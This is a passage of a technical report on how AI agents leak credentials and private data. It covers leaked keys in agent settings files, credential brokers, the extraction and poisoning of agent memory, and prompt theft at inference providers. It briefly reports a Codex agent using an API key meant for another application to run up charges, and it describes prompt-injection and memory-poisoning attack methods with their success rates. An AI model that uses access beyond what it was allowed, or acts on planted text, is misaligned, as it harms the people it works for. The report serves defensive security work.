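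The security company Apiiro searched public GitHub projects for these secrets and found 2,539 distinct ones in 1,994 repositories (Smith, 2026, *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub*). Of these, 1,379 were in current copies of the settings file, and the rest were in project histories, shared settings and saved conversations (IT Post, 2026, *「次から聞かないで」で鍵まで保存。Claude Codeの設定ファイルから秘密情報2,539件、Apiiroが公表*). Anthropic's head of Claude Code said the company was considering a feature to remove secrets.

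TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) covers a scan of published software packages by the security company Lakera. GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked secrets, counted leaked secrets in the files that connect agents to MCP servers.

| Where the secrets were | What the search found | Did they still work? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code settings files on GitHub | 1,379 secrets, in 1,122 of 104,185 files | Apiiro did not test them | IT Post |
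| Claude Code settings files in published packages | Credentials in 33 of 428 files | Yes | TechTalks |
| Agent instruction files on GitHub | About 100 confirmed secrets in about 100,000 files | 60% of those that Radware could test | Radware |
| MCP configuration files on GitHub | 24,008 secrets | GitGuardian confirmed 2,117 | GitGuardian |

Apiiro found a secret in 1.1% of the settings files it searched and Lakera in 7.7%, so neither figure is a general rate. All four searches covered public files, and private projects may hold more secrets because developers feel safer putting them there. The companies sell security products, which gives them a reason to stress the problem. But the live keys Radware found included some for production databases, so at least some of these leaks were serious.

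### One password through five stages

Kenney and colleagues divide the life of a leaked credential into five stages. At the propagation stage they list six kinds of place where copies can accumulate: the model's context, the conversation history, execution logs, memory and search indexes, generated code, and error messages. In a bad case, the ledger password could reach all six:

| Stage | What happens to the ledger password | Copies outside the ledger |
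|---|---|---|
| Introduction | The ledger software prints it in an error message | 1 |
| Propagation | The harness copies the message into the context, the saved conversation and a log; the assistant saves a note about the connection and writes a script to retry it | 6 |
| Trigger | A supplier's hidden text asks for the connection details, or the assistant quotes the error in an email to the software's support desk | 7 |
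| Execution | Someone who received the password logs in to the ledger | 7 |
| Persistence | The password keeps working until the company changes it | 7 or more |

This count includes the context as one copy, but the harness resends the context to the model's provider at every step, so the provider could receive the same password dozens of times.

An agent may reveal a key simply because someone asks for it. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, described how an attacker stole one of its API keys that March. A researcher was running agents on a rented server that was supposed to require a Google sign-in, but a flaw in the researcher's AI-built app silently disabled the check. The attacker asked an agent for its API key and used it for three weeks. The stolen usage would have cost about $600,000, although the model's developer had given METR the credits for free. Telling the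 agent to keep the key secret would have been weak protection, as the tests on system prompts showed.

METR did not notice sooner because it often runs very large tests and was used to odd error messages about usage limits. The key had no spending cap, and METR had no bill to check.

### A key can leak without entering the context

Like Codex, Claude Code sends its API key in the header of each web request, where the model never sees it. In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026), of the security company Check Point, show that the key could still be stolen. A settings file in a project could change where Claude Code sent its requests. If a developer opened a malicious project, Claude Code sent the key to the attacker's server before asking whether the developer trusted the project.

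According to Check Point, someone with a stolen key could also open files that a whole team shared through Anthropic's service. Related flaws let a project's settings run commands on the developer's computer without proper consent. Anthropic fixed all the flaws before Check Point published its findings, and Claude Code now contacts the service only after the user has confirmed that they trust the project.

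Check Point called the flaws critical, but The Hacker News (2026) lists the key leak as medium severity, 5.3 out of 10 on the standard scale, and says it was fixed in January 2026. The attacker had to get a developer to open the malicious project, but developers routinely open other people's code. The underlying mistake was allowing a file from an outsider to set where the key was sent.

### Brokered credentials

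A credential broker keeps the key away from the agent and also fixes where the key can go. In the design that Kenney and colleagues describe, it works as follows:

1. An administrator stores the key in the broker and records the one service it is for, such as the ledger's web address. The administrator also records how that service expects to receive the key.
2. The harness gives the agent a list of named connections, such as "ledger", without the keys.
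3. The agent writes a request and names the connection it wants to use.
4. The broker adds the key only if the request is going to the recorded address. This happens outside the environment where the agent's code runs, so the code can't read the finished request.
5. The service replies, and the agent receives the reply.

If the invoice assistant reached the ledger this way, it would never hold the password, so an error message on its side couldn't expose it. The ledger's software could still include a password in its reply, and the company would have to fix that separately.

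*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a similar design for healthcare. A small program runs beside each agent, holds all its keys and forwards its requests. It also limits how often the agent can send requests, how large they can be and where they can go. An audit of the organisation's earlier agents had found keys scattered across start-up scripts, project files and configuration files that any program on the machine could read. According to *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), many frameworks still guide developers to store keys unencrypted in environment variables, settings that programs on the machine can read.

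A broker is an attractive target because it holds every key. LiteLLM, for example, is a proxy that gives applications one route to many model providers. According to findings summarised in the newsletter tl;dr sec, attackers have exploited a flaw in LiteLLM that exposes the keys for every provider behind the proxy. A company that installs a broker therefore has to keep it updated and off the public internet.

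### A small test of one broker

On 27 September 2026, Kenney and colleagues tested Security Vault, a broker made by their employer, Corvic AI. They wrote down the result they expected from each of 16 probes, then ran the probes from inside the isolated environment where the product runs agents' code. All 16 results matched what they had written.

The most important probe was a request to GitHub that contained no key. GitHub returned the account's details, so the broker must have added the key on the way. Without that success, the other probes' failure to find a key could simply have meant that nothing was getting out. Those probes found no credentials in the code's environment variables or the usual places on disk. Three public services that send back whatever they receive also returned no key. OpenAI's service rejected a request because the request had no key, even though the GitHub connection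 was active at the time.

A second connection, to an economic data service called FRED run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, kept its key safe but did not work. The broker was set up to send the key in a header, but FRED requires it in the web address, so FRED rejected the request. Kenney and colleagues scored this failure separately from the security probes. Such failures matter in practice because a developer may paste the key into the prompt to get the work done.

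The test shows only that this product kept one working key out of the places the researchers looked. They did not test what happens if an approved service redirects a request to another address, or if an attacker takes over the approved service. They also did not run prompt injection attacks against an agent that used the broker, a test they call the most valuable next step.

### What a broker cannot prevent

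Kenney and colleagues also scored eight threats with and without a broker. They rated likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplied the two, for a maximum score of 25.

| Threat | Without a broker | With a broker |
|---|---|---|
| Over-privileged connection | 20 | 15 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| Reuse of a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Leak through logs or error messages | 16 | 8 |
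| Misconfigured connection | 9 | 6 |
| Secret pasted into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Key sent to the wrong service | 20 | 4 |
| Key found where the agent's code runs | 20 | 4 |

These scores are the judgements of the vendor's employees and only rank the threats, so a fall from 25 to 12 does not mean that the risk has halved. The pattern is still plausible, because the scores fall most for threats in which someone obtains the key and least for those in which the agent misuses it.

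A supplier's email could trick the invoice assistant into drafting a payment to the wrong account. The assistant would name the payment connection, and the request would go to the payment system's correct address. The broker is designed to check only that address, so it would add the key and miss the wrong account number. Keeping the key from the assistant still helps, because the attacker can't copy the key and keep using it after the company shuts the assistant down.

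The score for over-privileged connections barely changes because the broker does not change the key's permissions. If the key can be used to delete records in the ledger, the assistant can still delete them through the broker.

An agent can also misuse a key when there is no attacker. *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, reports that after a Codex session used up its subscription allowance, Codex wrote a program that used an API key from the project folder and ran up $453 in charges in one day. The user had put the key there for a different application. This is a single user's account. A broker would have hidden the key, but an agent with an approved connection to the same paid service could have run up the same bill, so the connection would also need a spending limit.

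### Narrower permissions and shorter lifetimes

Each connection should allow only what the task needs. Kenney and colleagues recommend separate credentials for reading and writing, and access under each user's own name rather than through a shared administrator token. The invoice assistant could have one credential that reads supplier records and another that creates draft payments. Neither credential should allow the assistant to release a payment. The clerk would do that with their own login.

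Narrow permissions take work to maintain. The company has more credentials to track, and the assistant will sometimes fail because it lacks a permission that a new task requires. Administrators may then grant broad access to stop complaints about these failures. Recording each connection's owner, purpose and permissions makes it easier to see which connections have gained more access than they need.

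Shorter lifetimes reduce how long a thief can use a stolen credential. If the company replaces a key every T days and a theft is equally likely at any time, the thief has on average:

T / 2 days

If the company replaces a key every 90 days, the thief can use a stolen one for 45 days on average. If a token lasts one hour, the average is 30 minutes, which could still be enough to copy the whole ledger. Short lifetimes therefore work best with limits on how much the agent can read at once.

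Temporary tokens often come with a refresh token, which a program uses to obtain new ones. Chen and colleagues found a skill for Google's office software that printed both kinds of token, so anyone who obtained its output could keep renewing their access. The broker should hold the refresh token. Even then, an attacker who controls the agent can use the connection for as long as the broker keeps renewing it, so the company needs a quick way to switch the connection off.

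Regular replacement, usually called rotation, also gives the company practice. If nobody has ever changed the ledger password, the company doesn't know which other programs will stop working when someone does. Rotation lets staff find out before a theft forces an urgent change.

### After a secret has entered a context

The company should replace the secret, because it can't be sure of finding every copy. Deleting the text is not enough. Chen and colleagues found that credentials which developers had removed from their own projects remained in more than 50 independent copies of those projects. For the ledger password, a sensible response would be:

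1. Create a new password, move the programs that need it, and then cancel the old one. If someone is already misusing it, cancel it first and accept the interruption.
2. Save the logs and a copy of the affected machine before cleaning anything up. METR did this with both the server and the researcher's laptop.
3. Replace the other credentials that were within the agent's reach. METR replaced all those on the server. Its attacker had also added a separate login key there, which would have kept working after a change of API key.
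4. Check the ledger's own records for logins since the password entered the context, especially from unfamiliar addresses.
5. Remove the remaining copies from saved conversations, memory notes, scripts and settings files, so that old copies don't confuse later searches or cause the assistant to try a dead password.
6. Fix whatever put the secret there.

Some secrets don't need the full response. A one-hour token that has already expired needs no replacement, though the company should still check how someone could have used it. The company can wait to change the password for an empty test database. It should change the ledger password the same day, even if that password has probably reached no one except the model's provider, because changing it is little work compared with losing the whole ledger.

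METR also shortened the lifetimes of its keys, monitored them for unusual use, and added spending alerts where it could. Alerts would be useful for the invoice assistant too, since its normal activity is predictable. A login to the ledger at night, or a search that returns hundreds of suppliers, should prompt someone to look. A company can also plant fake keys to trace leaks.

To prevent a repeat, Chen and colleagues recommend that harnesses remove recognisable credentials from printed output before the model reads it. This works well for API keys with a standard prefix, but a database password can be any string. A filter can catch database passwords too if it compares the output with the passwords in the broker, although it will miss any that a program has encoded or split across lines. For the ledger, the company should use such a filter and also change the software so that its error messages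 no longer contain the password.

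## Memory that lasts between sessions

If the invoice assistant saves a note containing the ledger password or an outsider's text, that note can put either back into the context weeks later. Closing the session doesn't prevent this, because memory is meant to carry information from one session to the next.

### What agents remember and when they load it

Assistants such as ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot remember the user's preferences, details of past projects and contacts, and standing instructions such as always citing sources, according to Microsoft's (2026) research on what it calls AI recommendation poisoning. Agents that carry out tasks may also save past requests and their solutions to use as examples.

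A user can dictate a memory entry. The model can also select something to save and call a memory tool, or the harness can have a model summarise recent conversations. An entry that a model writes may draw on anything in the model's context, including a supplier's email, and the user may never notice the entry.

The harness can load memory into every session or fetch it when it seems relevant. Claude's chat assistant does both, according to *The Memory Heist* (Paul, 2026). A daily process turns recent conversations into a few paragraphs about the user, which go into every new conversation. Claude can also search the full history when it needs more. In an earlier version, described in Willison's *Claude Memory*, each conversation started blank, and Claude searched the original chats only when the user invoked memory.

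Agents usually fetch memories by similarity. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) gives a typical rule for an agent whose memory M holds past requests qᵢ and their solutions sᵢ. The agent scores how closely each stored request resembles the new request q, using a similarity measure f, and loads the k best matches:

E(q, M) = {(qᵢ, sᵢ) : f(q, qᵢ) is among the k highest scores}

*What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes everything that survives a session from the part that the harness puts in the context at a given step. Stored text can't influence the model until it enters the context, which may be months later. In the paper's experiments, planted text always reached the later context if it was in a place that the harness loads by default, and about half the time if the agent had to fetch it.

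A captured request shows only p, so a reviewer who wants to know what the invoice assistant might see next month also has to read the whole memory store.

### Recovering other people's requests

*Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* reports an early systematic test of whether one user can extract what others have asked an agent. The researchers tried their attack, MEXTRA, on two agents running GPT-4o, one that answered clinicians' questions about medical records and one that shopped online. Each had 200 past requests in memory. The attacker could only send requests, as any user can.

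With 30 attack requests, the researchers recovered 50 stored user requests from the medical agent and 26 from the shopping agent. During the attack, the medical agent loaded 55 different records into its context and the shopping agent loaded 27, so nearly everything they loaded leaked. The other records stayed private only because the agents hadn't loaded them. The number of recovered records kept growing without slowing significantly up to 50 attempts, the most the researchers tried.

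The agents leaked less when they fetched fewer records at a time and when they matched requests by meaning instead of by spelling. One common method of matching by meaning reduced the number of records recovered from the medical agent from 50 to 20. These settings slow attackers down but don't keep them out. The test assumed that all users shared one memory, which is a poor design for medical records, and the researchers acknowledge that giving each user a separate memory would limit the damage.

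### Which outputs an outsider can see

In *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that private data leaks when the agent uses it and some trace appears in an output an outsider can observe, and that where the data is stored doesn't determine how much leaks. The output might be the agent's answer, the arguments of a tool call, or the result a tool returns.

They tested this with four agents and five models, sending 30 attack requests in each of five repeated runs. Two agents resembled those in the MEXTRA study. The third answered questions from a small set of documents, and the fourth used a tool. For each attempt, they recorded whether any of the private items the agent had selected leaked, and whether all of them did.

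| What the agent used, and what the outsider saw | Attempts that leaked something | Attempts that leaked everything selected |
|---|---|---|
| Memory, through the agent's answers or actions | 100% | 100% |
| Retrieved documents, through the answer | 80–98% | 0–21% |
| Tool data, through the tool call's arguments | 27–100% | 26–100% |
| Tool data, through the tool's returned result | 37–100% | 36–100% |

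The ranges show the differences between models. The two tool rows are the fairest test of the claim, because the task stayed the same and only the visible output changed. With three of the five models, an outsider learned something more often from the returned result than from the tool call's arguments. GPT-4o leaked something almost every time in both cases, but the share of complete leaks was 49% when the arguments were visible and 100% when the result was. DeepSeek leaked nearly everything either way. The visible output clearly mattered, but the choice of model often mattered more.

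The visible output can't account for the whole gap between memory and documents, because the memory agents had 200 records, the document agent had five, and their tasks also differed. The rates also come from deliberate attacks. When Huang and colleagues removed the explicit extraction cues from their requests, the tool agent leaked in fewer than 7% of attempts with every model.

To check the scoring, they read 200 sampled outputs by hand and found private information in 100 of them. Exact matching had detected 88 of these. In the other 12, the agent had reworded the information, so a filter that searches for stored text would miss about one leak in eight.

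A reviewer of the invoice assistant should therefore list who can see each output. The clerk sees the assistant's answers, while a supplier sees emails and the payment reference. If the payment system accepts only an invoice number as the reference, the assistant can't put a note about another supplier there.

### The July 2026 Claude case

In the attack that used a sequence of web links, Paul extracted the name, home city and employer from Claude's memory. Baba Aissa (2026), in *« Les gens leur confient tout »*, describes them as secrets stored there, and Willison identifies memories of past conversations as the private data at risk. Paul considers the memory system itself secure. The problem came from combining it with a tool that reads web pages.

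Anthropic closed the exit route by restricting that tool. It paid Paul no reward because, it said, it had already found the flaw internally.

The fix was sensible, but someone who asks Claude to look at a café's website doesn't need their employer's name in the context. A memory that loads in every conversation adds private data to those that would otherwise contain none. Oasis Security's *Claudy Day*, which describes a different attack on Claude, makes the same point about a basic session with no connected services. An assistant could leave the profile out when it opens unfamiliar pages, though its answers would be less personal.

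### Planting text for a later session

Xie and colleagues tested planted text in 486 cases involving shopping, travel and finance. In the first session, the agent received the attacker's request and could save something from it in memory, in a file or through a tool. The researchers then deleted the conversation and kept only what the agent had saved. In a new session, an innocent user made an ordinary request.

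An attack succeeds only if the agent saves the text, loads it later and then acts on it. The overall success rate is the product of the rates for each stage:

Success = saved × loaded, if saved × acted on, if loaded

The average was 41.9%. The shopping results show how differently the models reached their totals:

| Model | Saved | Loaded, if saved | Acted on, if loaded | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
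| GLM-5.1 | 37.0% | 93.3% | 100.0% | 34.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 68.4% | 84.6% | 88.4% | 50.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 93.7% | 77.4% | 62.1% | 44.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.3% | 74.4% | 39.6% | 28.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 97.5% | 98.7% | 68.8% | 66.2% |

In these shopping cases, GLM-5.1 often did not save the text but always acted on it once it was loaded. Llama saved almost everything but then ignored much of it, which may reflect a small model's limits more than caution. The test included none of the strongest models from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, so the average is a poor guide to how those models would behave.

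Attackers succeeded in 73.6% of attempts to plant a false fact, 35.5% of attempts to change an action and 6.8% of attempts to change a preference. When loaded text had no effect, it was most often because the agent had kept to its existing criteria for the decision. A false fact can work without overriding those criteria. The invoice assistant might resist a note telling it to favour one supplier but still believe a note saying that the supplier has changed banks.

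### Companies that plant recommendations

Ordinary businesses already try to write to assistants' memories. Over 60 days, Microsoft examined AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts that attempted this, from 31 companies in fields including health, finance and law. Most of the prompts were delivered through a "Summarize with AI" button on a web page. The button opened the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in that asked for a summary and told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Website owners can get the button from free tools marketed as a way to be cited more often in AI answers.

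These are counts of attempts, and Microsoft doesn't report how many people's memories changed. It notes that success varied between assistants and over time. In a demonstration with a fictional website, its researchers used such a button and then found the site listed as a trusted source in the assistant's saved memories. Microsoft doesn't name the assistant, so this is weaker evidence than a vendor confirming that someone had altered a customer's memory. It says only that several previously reported behaviours no longer work in its own Copilot. Embrace The Red's *Breaking Opus 4.7 with ChatGPT (Hacking Claude's Memory)* describes a test that used an image to plant false facts about a user in Claude's memory.

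The low success rate for preferences in Xie and colleagues' test suggests that a planted recommendation would often fail to sway a user who states clear criteria. It would probably matter more when someone just asks which product is best. Microsoft also warns that an assistant that has learned to trust a site may give extra weight to the site's comments, which anyone can write.

### Why the harm is hard to trace

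Suppose a supplier's email in March leads the invoice assistant to save a note that the supplier has a new bank account. In June, a clerk asks the assistant to pay that supplier, and the money goes to a thief. *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026) quotes David Kasabji of the security company Conscia, who says this delay is the main difference from ordinary prompt injection. The false entry takes effect "in a conversation the attacker has nothing to do with".

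An investigator who opens the June log finds an ordinary request, a note in the assistant's own words and a payment based on both. The hostile email appears only in the March log, which the company may no longer have. Microsoft's suggested searches for links that plant recommendations, for example, cover at most the past 30 days. Repeating the June request may not reproduce the fault, because an agent that fetches its memories might not load the same note again.

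Even an agent that recognises an attack may save it. IronCore Labs sent hostile emails to the agent OpenClaw, running ChatGPT 5.4. The agent recognised many of them as attacks but still copied or summarised parts of them into its daily memory files. IronCore calls this "prompt laundering". A later session could load the text without the rest of the email, which had made it look suspicious.

Prompt injection filters offer little help. Xie and colleagues tried four open-source filters on their attacks. The best one caught 14.8% in the session that planted the text and 36.2% when the text reappeared. The worst caught none in the first case and 0.4% in the second. A sentence about a supplier's bank account doesn't look like an attack. It is harmful because it is false, and a text filter can't check that.

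### Separate stores

Giving each user a separate store is the natural defense against MEXTRA, because a request can't fetch records from a store it has no access to. The reasoning is strong, but the MEXTRA paper doesn't test it. The harness should choose the store from the user's login, since a model could be persuaded to open another user's store.

Storing each user's memory separately doesn't protect it from the agent's own tools. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) tested an attack through an external tool that kept its influence over the agent across sessions. The attack extracted up to 80.0% of the stored records with no limit on how often users triggered it, and 47.0% after only 20 triggers. The Claude case also involved a single user's memory. Systems with separate stores therefore also need narrow tool parameters and limits on where data can be sent.

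The company could also divide the assistant's notes by supplier and load only the notes for the supplier it is paying. One supplier's planted text then couldn't affect payments to another. But the assistant also couldn't apply a useful lesson from one supplier's invoices to other suppliers' invoices.

### A recorded source for each entry

The harness should save each entry with its date, its session and a list of the outside material that was in the context when the model wrote it. The model shouldn't fill in this record, because hostile text could influence what it writes. Code can then apply rules based on the source, such as blocking any payment that depends on a note that drew on an email. The June investigator could also use the record to go straight to the March session.

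The evidence for this is indirect. Fei and colleagues stopped the attacks in their compaction tests by keeping the user's own words separate from the summary, but they tested only summaries within one session. Xie and colleagues recommend controls on how much influence stored text can have, but did not test any. A practical difficulty is that an assistant that reads email all day will almost always have outside text in its context, so the harness may mark nearly every note as untrusted.

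### Review before writing

If an agent doesn't save a bad entry, it can't load or act on it later. In the shopping cases, GLM-5.1 acted on every planted text it loaded, but the attack's overall success rate was only 34.6%, mainly because the model had saved so few of the texts. Across all models, explicit refusals accounted for 71.3% of the failures to save.

It is less clear who should review the notes. Filters miss most planted text, and a clerk who has to approve every note will soon stop reading them. The company could ask for approval only when a note draws on outside text or would change how the assistant behaves. That seems reasonable, but Xie and colleagues' results don't show how well people would spot a false note.

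A simpler rule is not to save facts that a trusted system already holds. False facts were the most successful kind of planted text. The assistant also doesn't need to save a supplier's account number when it can look it up in the ledger before each payment.

### Expiry

An entry that expires after 30 days can't cause a wrong payment three months later. Deleting old entries also leaves less to steal. The MEXTRA attack recovered 59 requests when the medical agent's memory held 500, and 31 when it held 50. The smaller store leaked fewer requests but a larger share of its contents (62%, compared with 12%), so expiry does little to protect the entries that remain.

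A note's expiry date should depend on when the information first arrived. If the assistant rewrites its notes every week and each rewrite counts as new, a planted sentence could last indefinitely. A fixed limit also removes useful notes, such as a clerk's preferred date format. The company could let the clerk's own instructions last and set an early expiry date for anything that came from outside.

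### Deletion that reaches summaries

Microsoft advises users to look through their saved memories, delete entries they don't remember creating and consider clearing the whole memory after clicking a suspicious link. Users can check and delete individual entries because Copilot lists them separately. Memory stored as a summary is harder to clean, because one paragraph may combine details from many conversations. If a user deletes one of those conversations, its details can remain in the summary and keep entering the context.

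To prevent this, the harness has to record which conversations went into each summary and rebuild the summary from those that remain. Claude's earlier design avoided the problem by searching the original chats instead of keeping summaries. IronCore's finding is the best evidence that deleting the original text isn't enough, since deleting the hostile emails would have left the agent's copies in its daily files.

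Memories can also move between products. Anthropic offers a prompt (reproduced in Willison, 2026) for asking another assistant to list everything it remembers, so that the user can import the list into Claude. A planted entry could move with the rest, and deleting it from the old assistant afterwards wouldn't remove it from the new one. Users don't usually see the whole memory at once, so reading the list before importing it is a good chance to catch such an entry.

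## Copies of the context held by providers, resellers and logs

Deleting a note from the invoice assistant's memory removes it only from the company's own store. The harness has probably sent the note to other companies many times already, because every model call contains the whole context. Most companies don't run the model themselves, and a request may pass through several businesses before it reaches the one running it.

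### The route of one request

Suppose the company buys access to its model through a router such as OpenRouter, which passes each request to one of many hosts, the companies that run the models. When the assistant is about to draft a payment, the harness sends the router the assistant's full context of 32,000 tokens.

| Who handles the request | What it can read | What it may keep |
|---|---|---|
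| The harness, on the company's server | Everything | The saved conversation and debugging records |
| A logging service | Whatever the harness reports, which may be the full request and reply | The same text, until someone deletes it |
| The router | The full request and reply | Billing records, and the text if logging is on |
| The model host | The full request and reply | Logs, records for detecting misuse, samples for testing |
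| A reseller or the model's developer, if the host forwards the request | The full request and reply | Whatever its own terms allow |

Encryption protects the request as it travels between these businesses, but each one normally decrypts it on arrival. The company may not know that the last of these businesses exists. Besides text, a routing gateway such as LiteLLM may hold the model providers' keys, database connection details and customers' policy data, according to Microsoft (2026).

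The security firm Security Arsenal describes a fake model service that someone set up to see who would use it. Directories of "free" models soon listed it, and a real coding agent connected. The agent's request contained the conversation history, a file listing, folder paths and a full list of the tools it could run on the developer's machine. The operator took no action, but a malicious one could have sent back instructions to run those tools. A dishonest host could also change the account number in the invoice assistant's draft payment, so the code that checks account numbers against the ledger has to run on the company's side.

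### Copies in a long session

An item that first goes out in call *j* and stays in the context until call *n* appears in n − j + 1 requests. If *h* businesses on the route store every request, together they hold:

copies = h × (n − j + 1)

If the ledger password enters the context in call 5 of a 40-call session, and the logging service, the router and the host all store requests, together they store 3 × 36 = 108 copies of it. In the sessions that Mason measured, an average byte of tool output stayed in the context for about 84 more turns, which would mean about 250 copies.

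This repetition makes a short interception more damaging. Someone who copies a host's traffic for five minutes gets the latest request from each active session, which contains most of what happened earlier in that session. Some model services store the conversation themselves so that the harness sends only the new text. This reduces the number of transmissions but leaves a copy of the conversation with the service.

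### The Dragos study

The strongest public evidence that outsiders read these copies comes from *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026), which the industrial security company Dragos published on 19 November. From July to November 2026, its researchers sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained its own canaries, which were web links and login details that appeared nowhere else. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* explains that the login details included working keys for Amazon Web Services (AWS), which opened empty accounts that recorded all activity. If someone used a canary, Dragos could identify the prompt it came from, along with the model, the router and the privacy setting.

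*Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that intruders were stealing data from three hosting companies, none of which knew until Dragos told them. The earliest breach dated from mid-July. In the largest breach, Dragos had sent a couple of hundred AWS keys, each in a single request, during a few short windows in late October. The thief took every request sent in those windows and tested some of the keys within hours. Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the host had rejected before any model ran, so Dragos thinks the thief was copying traffic as it arrived. Constantin adds that real customers' requests went through the same systems, and that the thieves almost certainly copied those too.

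In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests were flagged for zero data retention (ZDR), which is supposed to mean that nobody stores the prompt. Moore wrote that a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside.

On one marketplace that sends each request to the cheapest seller of a model, some sellers offered very low prices, turned on logging and read what customers sent. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) describes one seller on a home connection in France who took passwords from two prompts and typed the login attempts by hand. Customers could reach this marketplace without choosing it, because another router quietly forwarded some of its traffic there. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes and found a system it couldn't identify on several hundred of them. One seller added about 1,000 hidden tokens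 to every prompt, so customers' agents worked from text that neither they nor their users had written. China's Ministry of State Security had warned in June about data leaks through services that relay requests to foreign models, as The Star's *Leaks and backdoors* (2026) reports.

Dragos also found that a program run by a Chinese AI lab was opening the planted links. From July to October, it visited the links in over half of the test prompts Dragos sent to the lab's models. For requests marked "no data collection" or ZDR, the share was about two-thirds, so the flags gave no visible protection. The same program fetched links from prompts sent to US hosts that resell the lab's models. Dragos didn't name the lab in its report but later identified it as MiniMax, according to The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026), which cites Reuters. A large US provider also kept visiting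 one secret link for more than two months after a single request to its search service. A search service has reason to open a link once, but months of repeat visits are harder to explain.

These results don't show how often someone reads an ordinary prompt. The risk depended heavily on the host and the model, and could have been much lower for customers of a different host.

### What a canary can prove

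The use of a canary proves that a person or program obtained the text somewhere along the request's route, but identifying the company responsible requires comparing hosts and models. 송 (2026) reports in *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다* that links in MiniMax prompts drew visits whether MiniMax handled the request itself or another host forwarded it. Links in prompts to other models on the same hosts drew no visits, with one exception. This pattern points to MiniMax more than to the hosts or OpenRouter.

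Someone or something opened the MiniMax links 40 to 130 hours after the requests had finished, so a system must have stored at least the links until then. A visit doesn't prove that a person read the prompt, since security software opens links too.

In one case, a link appeared in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, 24 days after Dragos had sent it in a prompt. Six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it from the chat within two minutes, which suggests that people were involved. Dragos had told the provider only the link's first eight characters, and concluded that whoever posted the link had a stored copy of the full prompt. But the link could also have come from a log containing only links.

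Companies can plant canaries in their own tests, but if nobody triggers them, that is only weak evidence that nobody is reading the prompts. Nobody used the AWS keys planted in the MiniMax tests, so a researcher who had planted only keys might have concluded that the prompts were safe. A thief may recognise a canary and avoid it, or wait until the test is over. A competitor who wants the invoice company's prices can read them without opening a link or trying a password.

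### How OpenRouter, MiniMax and the hosts responded

On 22 November, OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers and withdrawn ZDR status from 125 endpoints, some only as a precaution. An endpoint is one provider's access point for one model. OpenRouter said the findings showed no breach of its own systems and that it had notified all potentially affected customers. It is adapting Dragos's method to keep testing, and it will require assurances and validation before restoring the status. Neither company has named its three providers or said whether they are the same three.

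MiniMax attributed the visits to security monitoring. According to its notice of 24 November, as summarised in *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), the monitoring system extracted links from some forwarded requests, stored them in security logs and automatically opened some of them. MiniMax has deleted the stored links and turned the system off on the routes it has confirmed. It says it found no sign, in the requests it checked, that prompts or replies had otherwise reached outsiders.

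This explanation fits the delayed visits, but it also confirms that MiniMax stored part of some requests marked ZDR. It doesn't explain the Feishu message or the later attempts to download private code mentioned in the prompts. MiniMax didn't comment on either, according to The News International.

Several hosts have also disclosed incidents. *Dragos* (Cornelißen, 2026) covers the first three in the table, NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) covers the fourth, and *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) covers the last.

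| Host | What happened | What outsiders could read |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | Its coding agent put an access token in public code | Samples of customers' prompts, mainly from four days in June and July |
| Phala | An attacker took over a server that lacked some of its usual protections | Requests to one DeepSeek model from 21 October to 8 November |
| Novita | A routing error sent some requests on to MiniMax | The forwarded requests |
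| NEAR AI | An attacker exploited a flaw in the software that runs the models | Requests in progress on one server, and the chat history and logs of 18 older agents |
| Fireworks AI | It had its second security incident | Customer data and some Notion AI chats |

The Together case partly confirms Dragos's account. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the stolen samples, which Together had collected for routine software testing, included five decoy credentials that security researchers had planted. Together has since made zero data retention (ZDR) the default for new accounts.

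### What zero data retention covers

A company that offers zero data retention (ZDR) promises not to routinely store prompts and replies after processing a request. It still has to read the text during processing, so ZDR can't stop an intruder from copying requests as they arrive. ZDR can limit what an intruder finds in storage, where Together's samples were.

Customers may confuse ZDR with two other settings: a host's agreement not to train on their data, and its policy on safety retention. A host that agrees not to train on the data may still store it. 송 notes that OpenRouter's documentation treats safety retention separately, so a host may keep prompts to detect misuse even if the customer has refused training. ZDR itself has an exception for required safety checks.

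A zero data retention (ZDR) commitment binds only the company that made it. If that company forwards a request, the next one has to make the same commitment. MiniMax told StreamLake, one of the hosts that forwarded requests to it, that it had used content moderation on its endpoint before 22 October and switched on ZDR afterwards. Earlier requests could therefore reach MiniMax with a ZDR flag even though it hadn't enabled ZDR. *What you're actually connecting to when you deploy OpenClaw* (dstreefkerk, 2026) had reported in March that MiniMax had no public ZDR offer that its author could find, so a customer who knew about the forwarding could have questioned the flag then.

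Rašić (2026), in *OpenRouter and AI supply chain (in)security*, calls the flag "sort of a wish, not a hard rule" and argues that the leaks were not a security breach, because the system worked as designed and some providers broke their promises. This account fits the resellers and MiniMax fairly well, but not the three hosts that had intruders, where a provider could have kept its promise and still lost the data.

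A customer can check a ZDR offer in several ways:

1. Ask the router and the host, in writing, who else receives requests, what they store for safety or testing, and for how long.
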